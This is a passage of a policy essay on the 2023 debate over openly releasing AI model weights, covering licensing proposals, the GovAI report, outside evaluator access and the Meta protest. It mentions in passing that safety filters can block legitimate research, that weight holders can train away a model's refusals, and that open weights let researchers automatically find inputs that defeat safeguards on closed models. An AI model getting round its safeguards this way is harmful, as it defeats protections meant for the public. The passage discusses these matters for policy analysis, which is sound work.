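The part on national security raises the biggest difficulty. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted Congress to use export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced AI models to China, Russia and other adversary nations. But people in those countries can download published weights or get a copy from someone who has them. If publishing weights counted as a transfer, this provision alone would prohibit the open release of any advanced model. If it did not, a company barred from selling a model to a Chinese buyer could still give it to everyone in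 China by publishing the weights.

Liability could have a similar effect. The senators wanted victims to be able to sue AI companies whose models violate civil rights, breach privacy or cause other harms that courts recognise. They mentioned both "companies and perpetrators", but did not explain how a court should divide the blame when a stranger alters a published model and uses it to hurt someone. A developer who might have to pay for harm done with any altered copy would have good reason not to publish a model, even with a licence.

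On paper, an open developer could meet most of the licensing conditions. The oversight body, the courts and whoever wrote the export rules would decide whether open release remained possible. The senators also wanted licensing to start sooner than did Anderljung and colleagues, who had advised against licensing models of GPT-4's generation.

### Could a government enforce a licence?

In June, before either of these proposals, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that malicious developers would train models without a licence. To catch them, a government would have to monitor data centres for customers using unusual amounts of computing power. It would also have to make this monitoring more intrusive over time and get other countries to join in, because training keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019,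 the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, an open language model among the most capable of the time, had cost less than $1 million.

The Falcon estimate is somewhat optimistic. It is based on 384 processors running for 60 days at cloud prices of $1.44 to $4.10 an hour each, which comes to $0.8 million to $2.3 million before any bulk discount. But the argument about falling costs does not depend on the lower figure. If language models followed the same trend as the image classifiers, one that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost a little over $2 million seven years later.

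Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that licensing only the most powerful models, which OpenAI and others favoured, might be more feasible, but they thought it would gain a few years at most. Anderljung and colleagues' proposal partly supports this view. They suggested lowering the compute threshold as algorithms improved, which would bring more developers under the rules, and they acknowledged that their approach assumed training would stay expensive. If millions of people could build a frontier model, they wrote, governments might do better to regulate uses and prepare defences. A supporter of licensing can still answer that a few years are worth having if people use them to prepare.

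Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI models, went further in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He pointed out that gaming computers contain the same processors used to train AI, and that the world had more computing power in use for games than for AI. Volunteers could connect their machines and train a model together, so he thought a government would have to monitor everybody's computer to prevent this. He cited as precedents projects such as Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to science. He expected such a campaign to be difficult to organise, and he cited no leading model trained this way.

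These arguments are mostly about secret training. A rule on open release would be easier to enforce, at least against large companies at home, because publishing a model is a public act. Regulators did not need to inspect data centres to find out that Meta had released Llama 2. But American regulators could not have enforced such a rule against the institute in the United Arab Emirates that built Falcon, and Americans could download its model as easily as one of Meta's. The enforcement objection therefore remains strong against a licence to train or any national rule on its own, but is weaker against a rule on what American companies publish.

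The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Kapoor and Narayanan that their two main claims, that licensing could not be enforced and that it would stifle competition, were in tension. If licensing stifles competition, it must be having some effect. He allowed for one exception, a rule that hurts other developers but not enough to stop them. More ordinarily, the claims can both be true if universities and small companies obey the law while criminals and foreign governments ignore it. Mowshowitz's point still has some force, because a licence that keeps out more competitors also keeps more models off the internet, which is what its supporters wanted.

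### Regulating uses or regulating models

Howard's alternative was to regulate what people do with AI. A model, he wrote, is a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others, and it affects nothing until someone connects it to something. He concluded that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". He compared models to computers and to pen and paper, whose makers do not have to guarantee that nobody will use them to write a blackmail note. He wanted the law to hold the person who does harm responsible, and to require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure and safety checks before the riskiest connections are made. François Chollet, an AI researcher, took the same position that November in a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, comparing limits on the size of models to limits on the size of databases.

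Anderljung and colleagues had considered rules for particular sectors but thought they would leave some of the gravest risks uncovered, because criminals, terrorists and hostile states are not as easy to regulate as hospitals or banks. Howard replied that they had not shown what those remaining risks were, and thought it would be better to protect the places where harm could happen. For example, if AI made it possible to produce a pathogen on a benchtop DNA printer, he thought securing all such printers would be a big job, but a much smaller one than restricting the world's computers.

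Regulating uses works well where an attacker has to pass through some physical bottleneck, and Anderljung and colleagues agreed that companies selling synthetic DNA should screen their orders. It helps less against fraud or sexual deepfakes, which need no laboratory, and liability deters only people whom the police can identify and who have something to lose. Howard's distinction between training a model and using it also omits the act in dispute, publishing the weights, which is the developer's last chance to influence what happens. The case for regulating uses therefore holds for most everyday harms but does not address the worry about a rare disaster for which no lawsuit could compensate.

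Howard was right, however, that open developers could never offer the same guarantee as the developer of an approved closed model. Even if they trained their model in the same way on the same data, anyone could fine-tune the published version. He concluded that the paper's standards were incompatible with open frontier models, and this was true of any model in which tests had found severe risks.

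### Concentration of power

Howard's deepest objection was that restricting access to models would concentrate power. He argued that nobody can make a general-purpose tool that is impossible to misuse, so the only way to keep people from misusing a model is to deny them direct access and give them a narrow service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company would still have the full model, which they could adapt to any purpose and use to build better ones, so their lead would grow. Others with enough money would train their own, and the unscrupulous would get one through bribery, blackmail or theft, while everyone else would have only the narrow service.

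Howard argued that if AI stops improving, the proposed rules would be unnecessary and perhaps unfair to competitors, but society could live with them. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the case the rules are meant for, he thought they would give a few companies and the licensing board more power than any state. Mowshowitz's criticism does not show this argument to be inconsistent, because Howard expected the rules to restrain ordinary people but not the powerful.

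Kapoor and Narayanan had more immediate concerns about a few companies supplying everyone. A security flaw in one model would expose thousands of apps built on it. If all employers used the same software, a job applicant it rejected might be rejected everywhere. The suppliers would also decide what chatbots may discuss, and could influence their users' opinions. These are real risks of concentration, but licensing would be only one of its causes. As the two noted, thousands of apps already relied on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and no government had required a licence for that. A popular open model can create the same dependence, although outsiders can at least inspect it. The objection is stronger against the senators' framework, which would have covered existing models, than against a threshold that exempted all but the largest models.

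They also described the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. This was plausible because Altman had asked Congress for licences, *Frontier AI Regulation* had four authors who listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and Howard said many of the others worked for organisations funded by investors in OpenAI and Google. But Bengio and Russell, who were academics, also supported licensing, and a good rule may still benefit a company.

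The charge is more convincing when applied to who would write the detailed rules. Anderljung and colleagues wanted AI developers to try out safety practices, working with academics and civil society, and expected some of these to become legal requirements. Companies that host their models would naturally try out practices that suit hosting, such as monitoring customers and withdrawing a model at short notice, and an open developer could not comply with either. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge the danger of capture and recommend consulting many interest groups and making regulators wait before they take jobs in the industry. The senators' framework also called for strong conflict-of-interest rules. These measures do more to prevent corruption among officials than to prevent standards that assume the developer keeps the weights.

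### The argument over Howard's essay

Howard's essay began as a deliberately critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*. Two of the paper's lead authors, Markus Anderljung and Jade Leung, gave him drafts before publication, and a third contributor, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen his criticism. But the two sides later disagreed about whether he had read the paper fairly.

Howard wrote that the paper failed to address the gap in power between people with full access to a model and people without it. The published version does warn that governments might abuse their new powers and that licensing could centralise power. To counter centralisation, it proposes that governments act against abuses of market dominance and support wide access to low-risk systems. But neither remedy would give outsiders the full version of a frontier model, which Howard thought they needed. He was less fair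 in writing that only bombing data centres and monitoring every computer could ensure compliance with the paper's proposals. The paper suggests neither, and a licence can be useful without stopping every unlicensed developer.

In a later online exchange, one participant wrote that a single mention on page 31 would hardly satisfy someone who saw centralisation as the main issue. The participant had become more sympathetic to Howard after relistening to a July 2023 discussion of the paper. One of the paper's lead authors replied that it was unreasonable to treat the group as indifferent to concentrated power, since several members had written about it before, but agreed that the paper should have said more.

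The lead author also recalled a seminar at which members of the group asked Howard whether he would still want to publish an AI system if it turned out to be more like an atom bomb than like the right to vote. He answered that AI is not like an atom bomb, which avoids the question. He gave a fuller answer in his essay, arguing that most people are not malicious and that society would be safer if all its experts could use the best models to find and counter threats. Whether he is right depends on how much such models help defenders compared with attackers, which Anderljung and colleagues listed among the things they did not know.

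## The Centre for the Governance of AI report, September 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* treated open release as one part of a wider problem. Markus Anderljung, one of its lead authors, also contributed to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a long report solely about open release, which Seger and colleagues submitted for publication online on 29 September 2023. Twelve of its 22 authors had ties to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and most of the others worked at universities or policy institutes. None listed an AI developer as an affiliation. According to a note on the first page, being an author did not mean endorsing every claim.

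The group wrote about "highly capable" models, meaning foundation models that do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as a person. They avoided the word "frontier" because the frontier moves, and a model that is dangerous today will still be dangerous after newer ones overtake it.

### The argument in outline

Seger and colleagues began with a concession, that open release had so far done clearly more good than harm for most software and AI. Their case for restraint in future has three premises:

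- Highly capable models may soon give people the means to cause extreme harm, such as serious physical harm on a large scale or the disruption of something society depends on.
- Publishing the weights of such a model would help people who want to cause this harm more than it would help those trying to prevent it.
- Developers can get many of the benefits of open release in less risky ways.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* concluded that some future models will be too risky to release openly, "at least initially". A model might become safe to release later, once society has better defences.

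If a model could clearly help someone kill tens of thousands of people, its developer should withhold it even if nothing could replace the benefits of openness. The premise about substitutes matters much more when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, which is usually the case.

### How open release makes misuse easier

Much of the risk argument was familiar by September. People who hold the weights can run a model without its filters and train away its refusals, and nobody can recall their copies. Seger and colleagues added that removing safeguards is easier than giving a model a dangerous ability it lacks. To add an ability, someone must assemble suitable training examples, pay for computing power, and have roughly the knowledge from a graduate course in machine learning, preferably with some practice.

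Open developers can use this difference by removing harmful material from the training data. Stability AI found that users could easily disable the filter on its first Stable Diffusion model, so it removed inappropriate images from the training data for later versions. Restoring the ability to generate such images is harder than disabling a filter. The approach suits narrow subjects better than broad ones, since a model trained without any biology would also be useless to biologists.

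Publishing one model's weights can also make other models less secure. Researchers had used the weights of downloadable models to search automatically for inputs that defeated those models' safeguards, and found that the method also worked against GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. An open release may therefore harm developers who keep their own models closed. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also learned of a weakness in their products from this research, which makes it an example of the outside scrutiny that open weights allow.

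Most people who build on a published model mean no harm, but they inherit its faults. They may use it for a purpose that nobody tested, or connect it to other tools and get a system with new abilities. If the original developer corrects a fault, these users may never hear about it, or the new version may not work with the rest of their software. Some would not want the correction, because a safety update to a model often removes an ability, whereas people usually update ordinary software to protect themselves or get a better program. Seger and colleagues gave the example of someone who uses an image generator to make nude art and would rather keep the old version.

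Seger and colleagues listed political influence campaigns, state surveillance, fraud, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons as possible misuses. Some of these depend on open weights more than others. A lone fraudster cannot train a large model, but a government that wants to watch its citizens can usually build or buy the technology. Seger and colleagues acknowledged that people also misuse closed models, and that open release makes misuse easier but does not cause it.

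### The cost of training and running a model

Seger and colleagues estimated the cost of training the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights, in answer to the possible reassurance that few people have the money and skill to misuse a large model. Meta had reported that the training took about 1.72 million hours of processor time, which comes to between $1.7 million and $3.4 million at $1 to $2 an hour.

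Running the model costs far less than training it. The weights take up about 129 gigabytes, which fit on two processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Anyone could rent the pair for about $4 an hour. At that rate, the cost of training the model would pay for running one copy continuously for 49 to 98 years. The true gap is wider, because the training figure leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments.

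Once a developer has published a model, the high cost of training no longer limits who can use it. The cost of using it for a crime depends on how many prompts the crime requires. Seger and colleagues put the cost of a 750-word prompt at between 0.2 and 6 cents, so a million prompts would cost between $2,000 and $60,000. That would matter to a spammer, but someone looking for a single weakness in a power company's software might need only a few answers.

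The estimate shows that price does little to stop misuse, but this is also true of closed models, which people could use for a small fee or for nothing. Open release adds the chance to use a model without safeguards or monitoring. Other obstacles remain, since a person who has instructions for growing a pathogen still needs a laboratory and the skill to work in it.

Training costs were also falling, as Kapoor and Narayanan had pointed out when they argued against licensing. Seger and colleagues cited estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that training an equally powerful model cost $450,000 in September 2022.

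### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Many programmers believe that openness makes software safer, because more people look for flaws and fix them. Seger and colleagues doubted that this holds for highly capable models, and based their reasoning on Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). That paper followed the argument over OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI described its delay as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of warning a software company about a flaw before telling the public. One of two students who rebuilt GPT-2 objected that security researchers often wait only about a month.

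Shevlane and Dafoe asked when such comparisons hold, and identified several factors that determine whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Seger and colleagues grouped these into five. The table applies them to a bug in ordinary software and to a flaw in a published model, such as helping with fraud once someone has removed its refusals.

| Factor | Software bug | Flaw in a published model |
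| --- | --- | --- |
| Would people have obtained the knowledge anyway? | Attackers often would, because bugs are fairly easy to find | Few attackers could train a comparable model themselves |
| Can they make use of it? | Sometimes with very little skill, if someone publishes a ready-made attack | Running a copy is cheap, but adding new abilities takes more skill |
| How many more people will work on a solution? | Often many, including the company and outside programmers | Many can study the weights, but few can afford to work on the largest models |
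| Is there an effective solution? | Usually a patch, often within weeks, that removes the bug completely | Often only a partial one, because nobody fully understands how the model works |
| Can the solution reach everyone who needs it? | Usually, through automatic updates | Old copies keep working, and some defences require people to change their habits |

Shevlane and Dafoe's main reason for treating AI differently was that people would need to change their habits. They described a case in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful, deeply ingrained and impossible for a programmer to patch. A detector might help, but a telephone company using one would have to listen to everyone's calls and would sometimes flag real people's voices as artificial.

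Their framework also suggests that publication most helps people who are capable enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves, a group that Shevlane and Dafoe placed in a "Goldilocks zone". They noted that model weights are especially useful to those who cannot afford to train a model. With Llama 2, this would include almost anyone who could spend a few dollars on processor time but not the few million needed to train a model.

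"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" rejects a common defence of publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. It argues that researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do, because otherwise everyone can use the same excuse. This rule makes sense for a profession that can agree on standards, but it was harder to apply to a single company in 2023, when an institute in the United Arab Emirates had already released a model better than LLaMA. If a foreign developer is going to publish regardless, a company that holds back gives up the benefits and prevents little of the harm. The case for restraint is therefore much stronger if all developers are bound by it than if only one company follows it.

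The five factors offer doubtful support for Seger and colleagues' second premise. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argued that publishing AI research would help misuse more than defence "in a significant fraction of cases", and that this would happen more often than in computer security. They considered only deliberate misuse, left out the wider benefits of publication, and warned that their framework should not settle publication policy by itself. Seger and colleagues also called their conclusion tentative, writing that the balance between misuse and defence would vary with the model, its use and the parts released, and that better defences might appear.

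*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argues that open release favours attackers more in AI than in software. That could be true even if defenders came out ahead in both fields. To justify withholding a model, one has to show that attackers would gain more from it than defenders would.

Cybersecurity shows why the answer may differ from one use to another. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief published that December, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) pointed out that Google had used code-writing models to find many more vulnerabilities in open-source software. When a model's dangerous ability is finding software bugs, defenders can use the same ability to find the bugs and fix them with ordinary patches, an advantage they don't have against a pathogen.

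### Substitutes for outside testing and shared progress

Seger and colleagues examined three benefits of open release and proposed substitutes for each. The first benefit was evaluation by outsiders. They thought a company could get much of the same help with simple bugs, such as a data leak, by paying people to report them, but that openness was more valuable for complex safety problems, such as the unexpected capabilities that *Frontier AI Regulation* had described.

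One alternative to open-sourcing is staged release, as with GPT-2, but with every version kept behind a controlled interface. Seger and colleagues reasoned that a developer that has to keep adding safeguards between stages should not publish the weights, because users could remove those safeguards. A developer that releases in stages can lose customers to competitors that do not wait.

Developers can also invite auditors and testers to examine a model before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or offer the public rewards for finding problems. When OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 submissions for prizes worth $20,000 in total, but OpenAI found few problems that its own testers had missed. Its testers may have been thorough, or outsiders may have been unable to find much more through the ordinary interface. Seger and colleagues said it was unclear how much using that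 interface limited them.

They next considered whether openness speeds up progress, and found that it depends on the work.

- **New applications** gain the most, because thousands of developers can adapt a published model to their own needs.
- **Safety research** gains in some areas. Researchers who measure a model's behaviour can often manage with its answers, while those who try to change its behaviour need to fine-tune it, and those who study its internal workings need something close to full access.
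- **More powerful models** gain the least. Training a leading one already cost $10 million to $100 million, which few groups outside the big companies could pay. Seger and colleagues added that people disagreed about whether faster progress of this sort was desirable at all.

"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" says that interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, was not yet held back by a lack of access to the largest models, because its methods were too immature to use on them. This judgement was about 2023 and becomes less useful as the methods improve.

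As substitutes for open-sourcing, they proposed giving application developers add-ons approved by the model's owner, or a private copy of the weights after an identity check. They proposed giving researchers a special interface with more freedom to fine-tune and inspect the model than ordinary customers have. They recognised the danger of "independence by permissions", in which academics may work independently but study only what the company's access rules allow. They suggested that a separate body, such as the British government's new AI taskforce, could decide who gets access and how much.

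The private copies are hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. Seger and colleagues warned in a footnote to expect frequent leaks of weights, and cited LLaMA, which Meta had shared in this way. They recommended careful vetting and a hidden fingerprint in each copy. A fingerprint might identify whoever leaked the weights, and so deter some people, but it cannot undo the leak. For a model too dangerous to publish, only the research interface avoids this risk.

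### Four meanings of "democratising" AI

The remaining benefit was wider control over AI. Supporters of open release often said that it "democratises" the technology, and Seger and colleagues distinguished four things this might mean.

Democratising *development* means letting more people help design and build AI. Open release helps this kind of democratisation most, because anyone can study and modify the model. However, it does not pay for training a new model from scratch, and open-source developers are themselves fairly uniform in wealth, gender and nationality. The original company may also gain influence in the long run, because it can put outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools.

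Democratising *use* means letting more people benefit from AI. Open release lets developers adapt a model to different needs, though most people also need a simple app. People can benefit even from a model they don't use themselves. A laboratory could restrict access to a drug-discovery model, because someone might use it to design poisons, and still share the medicines.

Democratising *profits* means spreading the money that AI earns. A free model leaves more of that money with users and puts pressure on companies that charge for theirs. Seger and colleagues thought this pressure would be limited at the most advanced level, where few can afford to compete. They suggested taxation, and having companies promise in advance to give away a share of any enormous profits.

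Democratising *governance* means giving the public a say in decisions about AI, and open release does less for this than for the other forms of democratisation. Someone who downloads Llama 2 gets no say in what Meta trains next. Publishing a model is itself a decision about AI, and a company can make it alone on everyone's behalf.

The report proposed governing AI through citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, oversight boards with public members, and regulation by elected governments. A trust could also act on the public's behalf by holding a "golden share" in a company, which can outvote all the other shares. Meta had already run public deliberations on some of its policies, and OpenAI was offering grants for experiments. These arrangements can be fragile if they depend on a company's goodwill. Twitter, for example, dropped its plans for a similar trial after it changed owners.

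Separating the four meanings is useful because people who praise openness often switch between them without noticing. But the proposed substitutes do not fully answer Jeremy Howard's fear that a few companies would have the full model while everyone else got a narrow service. An assembly might influence what a company does with its model, but the company would still hold the weights. For people who distrust both companies and governments, the main attraction of open release is that they can keep using their own copy whatever the company or the assembly later decides.

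### What outside evaluators have received

In 2023 the research interface that Seger and colleagues hoped for was mostly a proposal. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reviewed how companies treated outsiders who tested their models for dangerous abilities. They found that these evaluators could often only send a model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. The evaluators usually received little technical information about the model, and had days to work on it when they needed weeks.

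Anthropic gave outside evaluators a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. Under a European Union code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that in about a week, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually have no time to design new tests or repeat those that fail. Evaluators may also be unable to check what a company tells them. The evaluation group METR, for example, received OpenAI's assurance that its findings did not contradict the company's own results, rather than the results themselves.

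Charnock and colleagues distinguished three levels of access:

| Access to the model | What evaluators can do | Information about the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers | Minimal |
| Grey-box | Also fine-tune it on their own data and see some of its internal calculations | Substantial |
| White-box | Inspect and change its internal calculations and control how fine-tuning works | Comprehensive |

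Judged by the research needs that Seger and colleagues describe, the usual black-box access is enough for much of the work on measuring a model's behaviour, but too little for most research on changing that behaviour or understanding how the model works. Black-box tests can also miss dangerous abilities that deeper tests reveal, which weakens the risk assessments that the 2023 report relied on.

The companies have reasons for caution. Evaluators with deeper access could learn trade secrets or leak ways round the safeguards, and company staff have to supervise them. Some technical methods that would let outsiders study a model without seeing secret information still need too much computing power for routine use. But companies can give evaluators four weeks with a model without any new technology, and Charnock and colleagues thought confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and other practices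 from established industries could deal with much of the remaining risk. They also reported some improvement, including longer evaluations and more access to models' written reasoning.

Their review covers evaluators whom companies had chosen to work with, so other academics have probably received less. Some companies do let ordinary customers fine-tune a closed model, within limits. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes two further difficulties for academics. Companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. Safety filters can also block legitimate work, such as a simulation of online behaviour that has to include abusive messages. Open weights solve both problems, though Kapoor and colleagues noted that some research, such as tracing the sources of a model's biases, also requires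 the training data.

Structured access has therefore delivered only part of the benefit hoped for in the 2023 report. It may still work, since companies could offer more access. But a developer comparing open release with its substitutes should consider the access outsiders will actually get, which was usually limited as of early 2026. Outsiders also still depended on published weights to develop some of the methods they wanted to use on closed models. Charnock and colleagues, for example, drew partly on experiments with open-weight models to show what deeper access can reveal.

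### The five recommendations

Seger and colleagues ended with five recommendations:

1. Both companies and governments should accept that certain future models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.
2. Developers should make a rigorous risk assessment before deciding, and consider how people might fine-tune or otherwise alter the model.
3. Developers should consider alternatives that offer some of the same benefits with less risk.
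4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should work out detailed standards for when to release each part of a model.
5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough.

The report's most practical advice is on risk assessment. Seger and colleagues wrote that testers must be able to fine-tune a model before its release. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, published the same month, had left open whether testers should examine a model only as the company built it. Seger and colleagues also wanted a more thorough assessment for an open release than for a closed one, because the developer cannot reverse an open release.

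The standards would cover more than weights. A developer can separately publish the code that runs a model, the code that trained it, its data and its documentation, and each makes different things possible. Someone with the weights can easily write the code to run them, but someone with only the training code still needs a great deal of computing power to train a model. Good standards might therefore let developers publish material that is useful for research and does little for misuse. Seger and colleagues left most of the work on these standards to others and wanted open-source developers to have a central part in it.

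The report discussed legal liability, fines and licences as means of enforcement, without choosing among them. Courts could make a developer pay for harm it should have foreseen, but only after the harm had happened, and it might be hard to prove the developer's link to the harm when a criminal had altered the model. Only regulation could prevent a dangerous release, but complying with it would cost companies more, and the industry might capture the regulator.

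Bommasani and colleagues argued that liability for altered versions of a model would fall hardest on open developers. They also argued that requiring licences for models that take a lot of computing power would miss the best-documented harm, the use of image generators to make sexual pictures of children and of people who have not consented. Those generators take far less computing power to train than large language models. The objection to licensing is stronger against *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed a compute threshold, than against the GovAI report, which did not. But the GovAI recommendations concern highly capable models and extreme harms, so they would do little about these pictures either.

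### The missing prediction and the missing threshold

How much the recommendations require depends on when dangerous models will arrive, and the report is inconsistent about this. In the main text, Seger and colleagues called it "prudent to assume that the next generation" of foundation models could be capable enough to pose extreme risks. They went further in a footnote, writing that it was prudent to expect in the near future models at the next level of Anthropic's scale of danger, which would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. But in a footnote to the first recommendation, they wrote that they "do not make any predictions about how risky the next generation" would be.

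The statements are just about compatible. A government can prepare for a danger it thinks merely possible, just as a person can buy fire insurance without predicting a fire. But preparation has drawbacks, and how much of it is reasonable depends on how likely the danger is, which the group declined to estimate.

The anonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) made the sharpest criticism of the footnote, in the discussion under *Propaganda or Science*. Taken literally, 1a3orn noted, the first recommendation is that developers should not publish a model if the risks outweigh the benefits. That is "almost tautologically true", and nobody in the dispute would have disagreed with it. 1a3orn also found it hard to reconcile such caution with detailed proposals for standards and enforcement, which one would write for a danger expected soon.

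The recommendation would have been more specific if the report had set a threshold. "As well as, or better than, a human" describes a broad kind of ability, but Seger and colleagues named no test that a model would have to pass or fail, and no level of expected harm at which a developer should stop. Meta could have accepted all five recommendations and still published its next model after judging the benefits to be greater, while someone who feared catastrophe could have followed the same report and withheld that model.

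Seger and colleagues had some reason to leave this open. The science of testing was young, and a number chosen in 2023 might soon have looked foolish. They also said that their recommendations were preliminary and that the right practice would depend on the case. But they could still have assigned the burden of proof. *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested that developers of frontier models wait until they could show that release was safe. Seger and colleagues asked developers to consider other forms of release by default, but only after finding that a model posed significant threats that its benefits did not outweigh. They gave no rule for a model whose safety was still in serious doubt after testing.

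Later writers tried to be more definite. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* concerns models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Its author estimates that releasing such models openly would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year on average than keeping them behind good safeguards. Most of these deaths would come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author reckons killed about 30 million people. An added chance of 0.1% a year would mean 30,000 deaths, so the estimate requires an added chance of about 0.3%, or deadlier pandemics. The author calls the figure quite uncertain, but readers can see which numbers to dispute, which they cannot do with the 2023 report. GovAI returned to the problem in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report on how to turn tests of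 a model's abilities into assessments of risk.

### The dispute over the biological evidence

1a3orn's main complaint was about evidence. The blogger followed up every source that Seger and colleagues had cited on biological risk, and asked whether a model could provide information that people could not easily get elsewhere, and whether people were prevented from making biological weapons by a lack of information or by something else, such as a lack of equipment or laboratory skill.

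None of the sources passed. The best evidence came from Anthropic, which had reported that models without safeguards could give a malicious person more help than the internet alone, but had not published its data. An overview that Seger and colleagues cited described the risks as "still largely speculative". The only experiment among the sources had no comparison group using ordinary web search. The GovAI report also mentioned a tester who got GPT-4 to devise a new molecule and order it for delivery to the tester's house. 1a3orn pointed out that the tester had first connected GPT-4 to several chemistry and search tools, and that someone able to do this might not have needed the model.

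Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that a number of AI researchers had shared the post on social media. The post's opening summary exaggerated when it described the report as a call to ban powerful open-source language models. Several people replied that Seger and colleagues had not proposed banning any existing model and had explicitly said they did not consider existing models too risky. The report warned about later models, so evidence that the models of 2023 were harmless would not have refuted it.

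Other readers defended the forecast itself. One argued that if future models could help substantially with curing cancer, they would probably help with biological weapons too, because the two kinds of research overlap. Another, who supported open source, agreed that AI would become useful for making weapons, but said that paper and electric light were useful for that too. This reader wanted evidence that AI helped weapon-makers more than it helped people in general. Shevlane and Dafoe had raised a similar question about attackers and defenders, which the GovAI report had answered only in general terms.

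1a3orn also pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had funded GovAI and much of the biological research that the report cited. The blogger suggested that Open Philanthropy had either overlooked the weakness of the experiments or got the conclusion it wanted. One reader answered that it had also funded research that found AI to be an unimportant contributor to biological risk. The accusation about motives was speculative, but the blogger's check of the citations does not depend on it. One of the report's co-authors accepted in the discussion that the post made "valid criticism" of the biological literature they had cited and of how strongly they had put the case.

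## Other institutes' guidance and the protest at Meta, September to December 2023

On 29 September 2023, the day Seger and colleagues submitted their report, protesters gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco to call on the company to stop publishing model weights. This demand went much further than the report's recommendations. By mid-December, a non-profit coalition, a security think tank, a group of well-known scientists and a former Meta employee had published their own proposals. All four favoured some kind of restraint, but they disagreed about which models it should apply to and who should impose it.

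### The protest at Meta

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, organised the protest and announced it ten days beforehand. In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, Elmore (2023) asked Meta to stop the "irreversible proliferation" of model weights, take AI risks seriously, and take responsibility for harm caused by its AIs. A press notice in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) put the first demand more plainly, as a call for Meta to stop releasing weights publicly. Elmore singled out Meta because, unlike the other leading laboratories, it planned to keep releasing them.

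"Proliferation" is the usual word for the spread of nuclear weapons, and Anderljung and colleagues had already used it for the spread of dangerous models. "Irreversible" is accurate, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. Whether the comparison with weapons is fair depends on what the models can do. Elmore went further than the institutes by calling Meta's existing models "fundamentally unsafe" because anyone could remove their safety measures. Seger and colleagues agreed that people could remove them, but did not think existing models were too risky to publish. Removing safeguards is a serious danger only if the model can do serious harm without them, and the call does not argue that Llama 2 could.

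Elmore's better argument was that Meta was going to release more advanced models and should change its policy first. But the demand to stop public releases would still allow restricted ones, which can leak. Meta had shared the first LLaMA only with approved applicants, and it leaked within a week.

beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*, which excerpts a report from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, also mentions people with the opposing view, who thought openness was the only way to ensure trust in the technology.

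### Partnership on AI's advice by type of model

Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities, civil-society groups and media organisations. On 24 October, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit, it published a draft of *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) for public comment. The guidance is voluntary and addresses "model providers", the organisations that train foundation models.

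A developer visits a website, chooses one of three types of model and one of four types of release, and gets a list of recommended practices drawn from 22 guidelines. The advice on open release differs greatly between the three types of model:

- **Specialised models**, such as music generators, need fairly light testing and documentation.
- **Advanced models** include chatbots, image generators and scientific models that someone could misuse for a chemical or biological attack. Their developers should test them internally, give outside researchers access before release, and publish a licence that prohibits harmful uses.
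- **Frontier models** are significantly more capable than the current state of the art. For these, the website offers no list of practices for open release. It advises developers to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access", and adds that open release may become viable once they have demonstrated adequate safeguards.

Boucher, a blogger who tried the website soon after its launch, summed up the advice on frontier models as "don't do that". The summary is accurate for the short term, but the advice allows for a later change of mind.

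The advice on advanced models settles a question that Blumenthal and Hawley's framework had left open. Partnership on AI told developers to check before release whether further fine-tuning could undo a model's safety features, and to build in safety features that users could not easily remove. Seger and colleagues had written a month earlier that no reliable method of building such features existed, so a developer who took the advice literally could not have published an advanced model. For a model that fails the check, the website gives only the general advice to address the risk and adapt the release plan.

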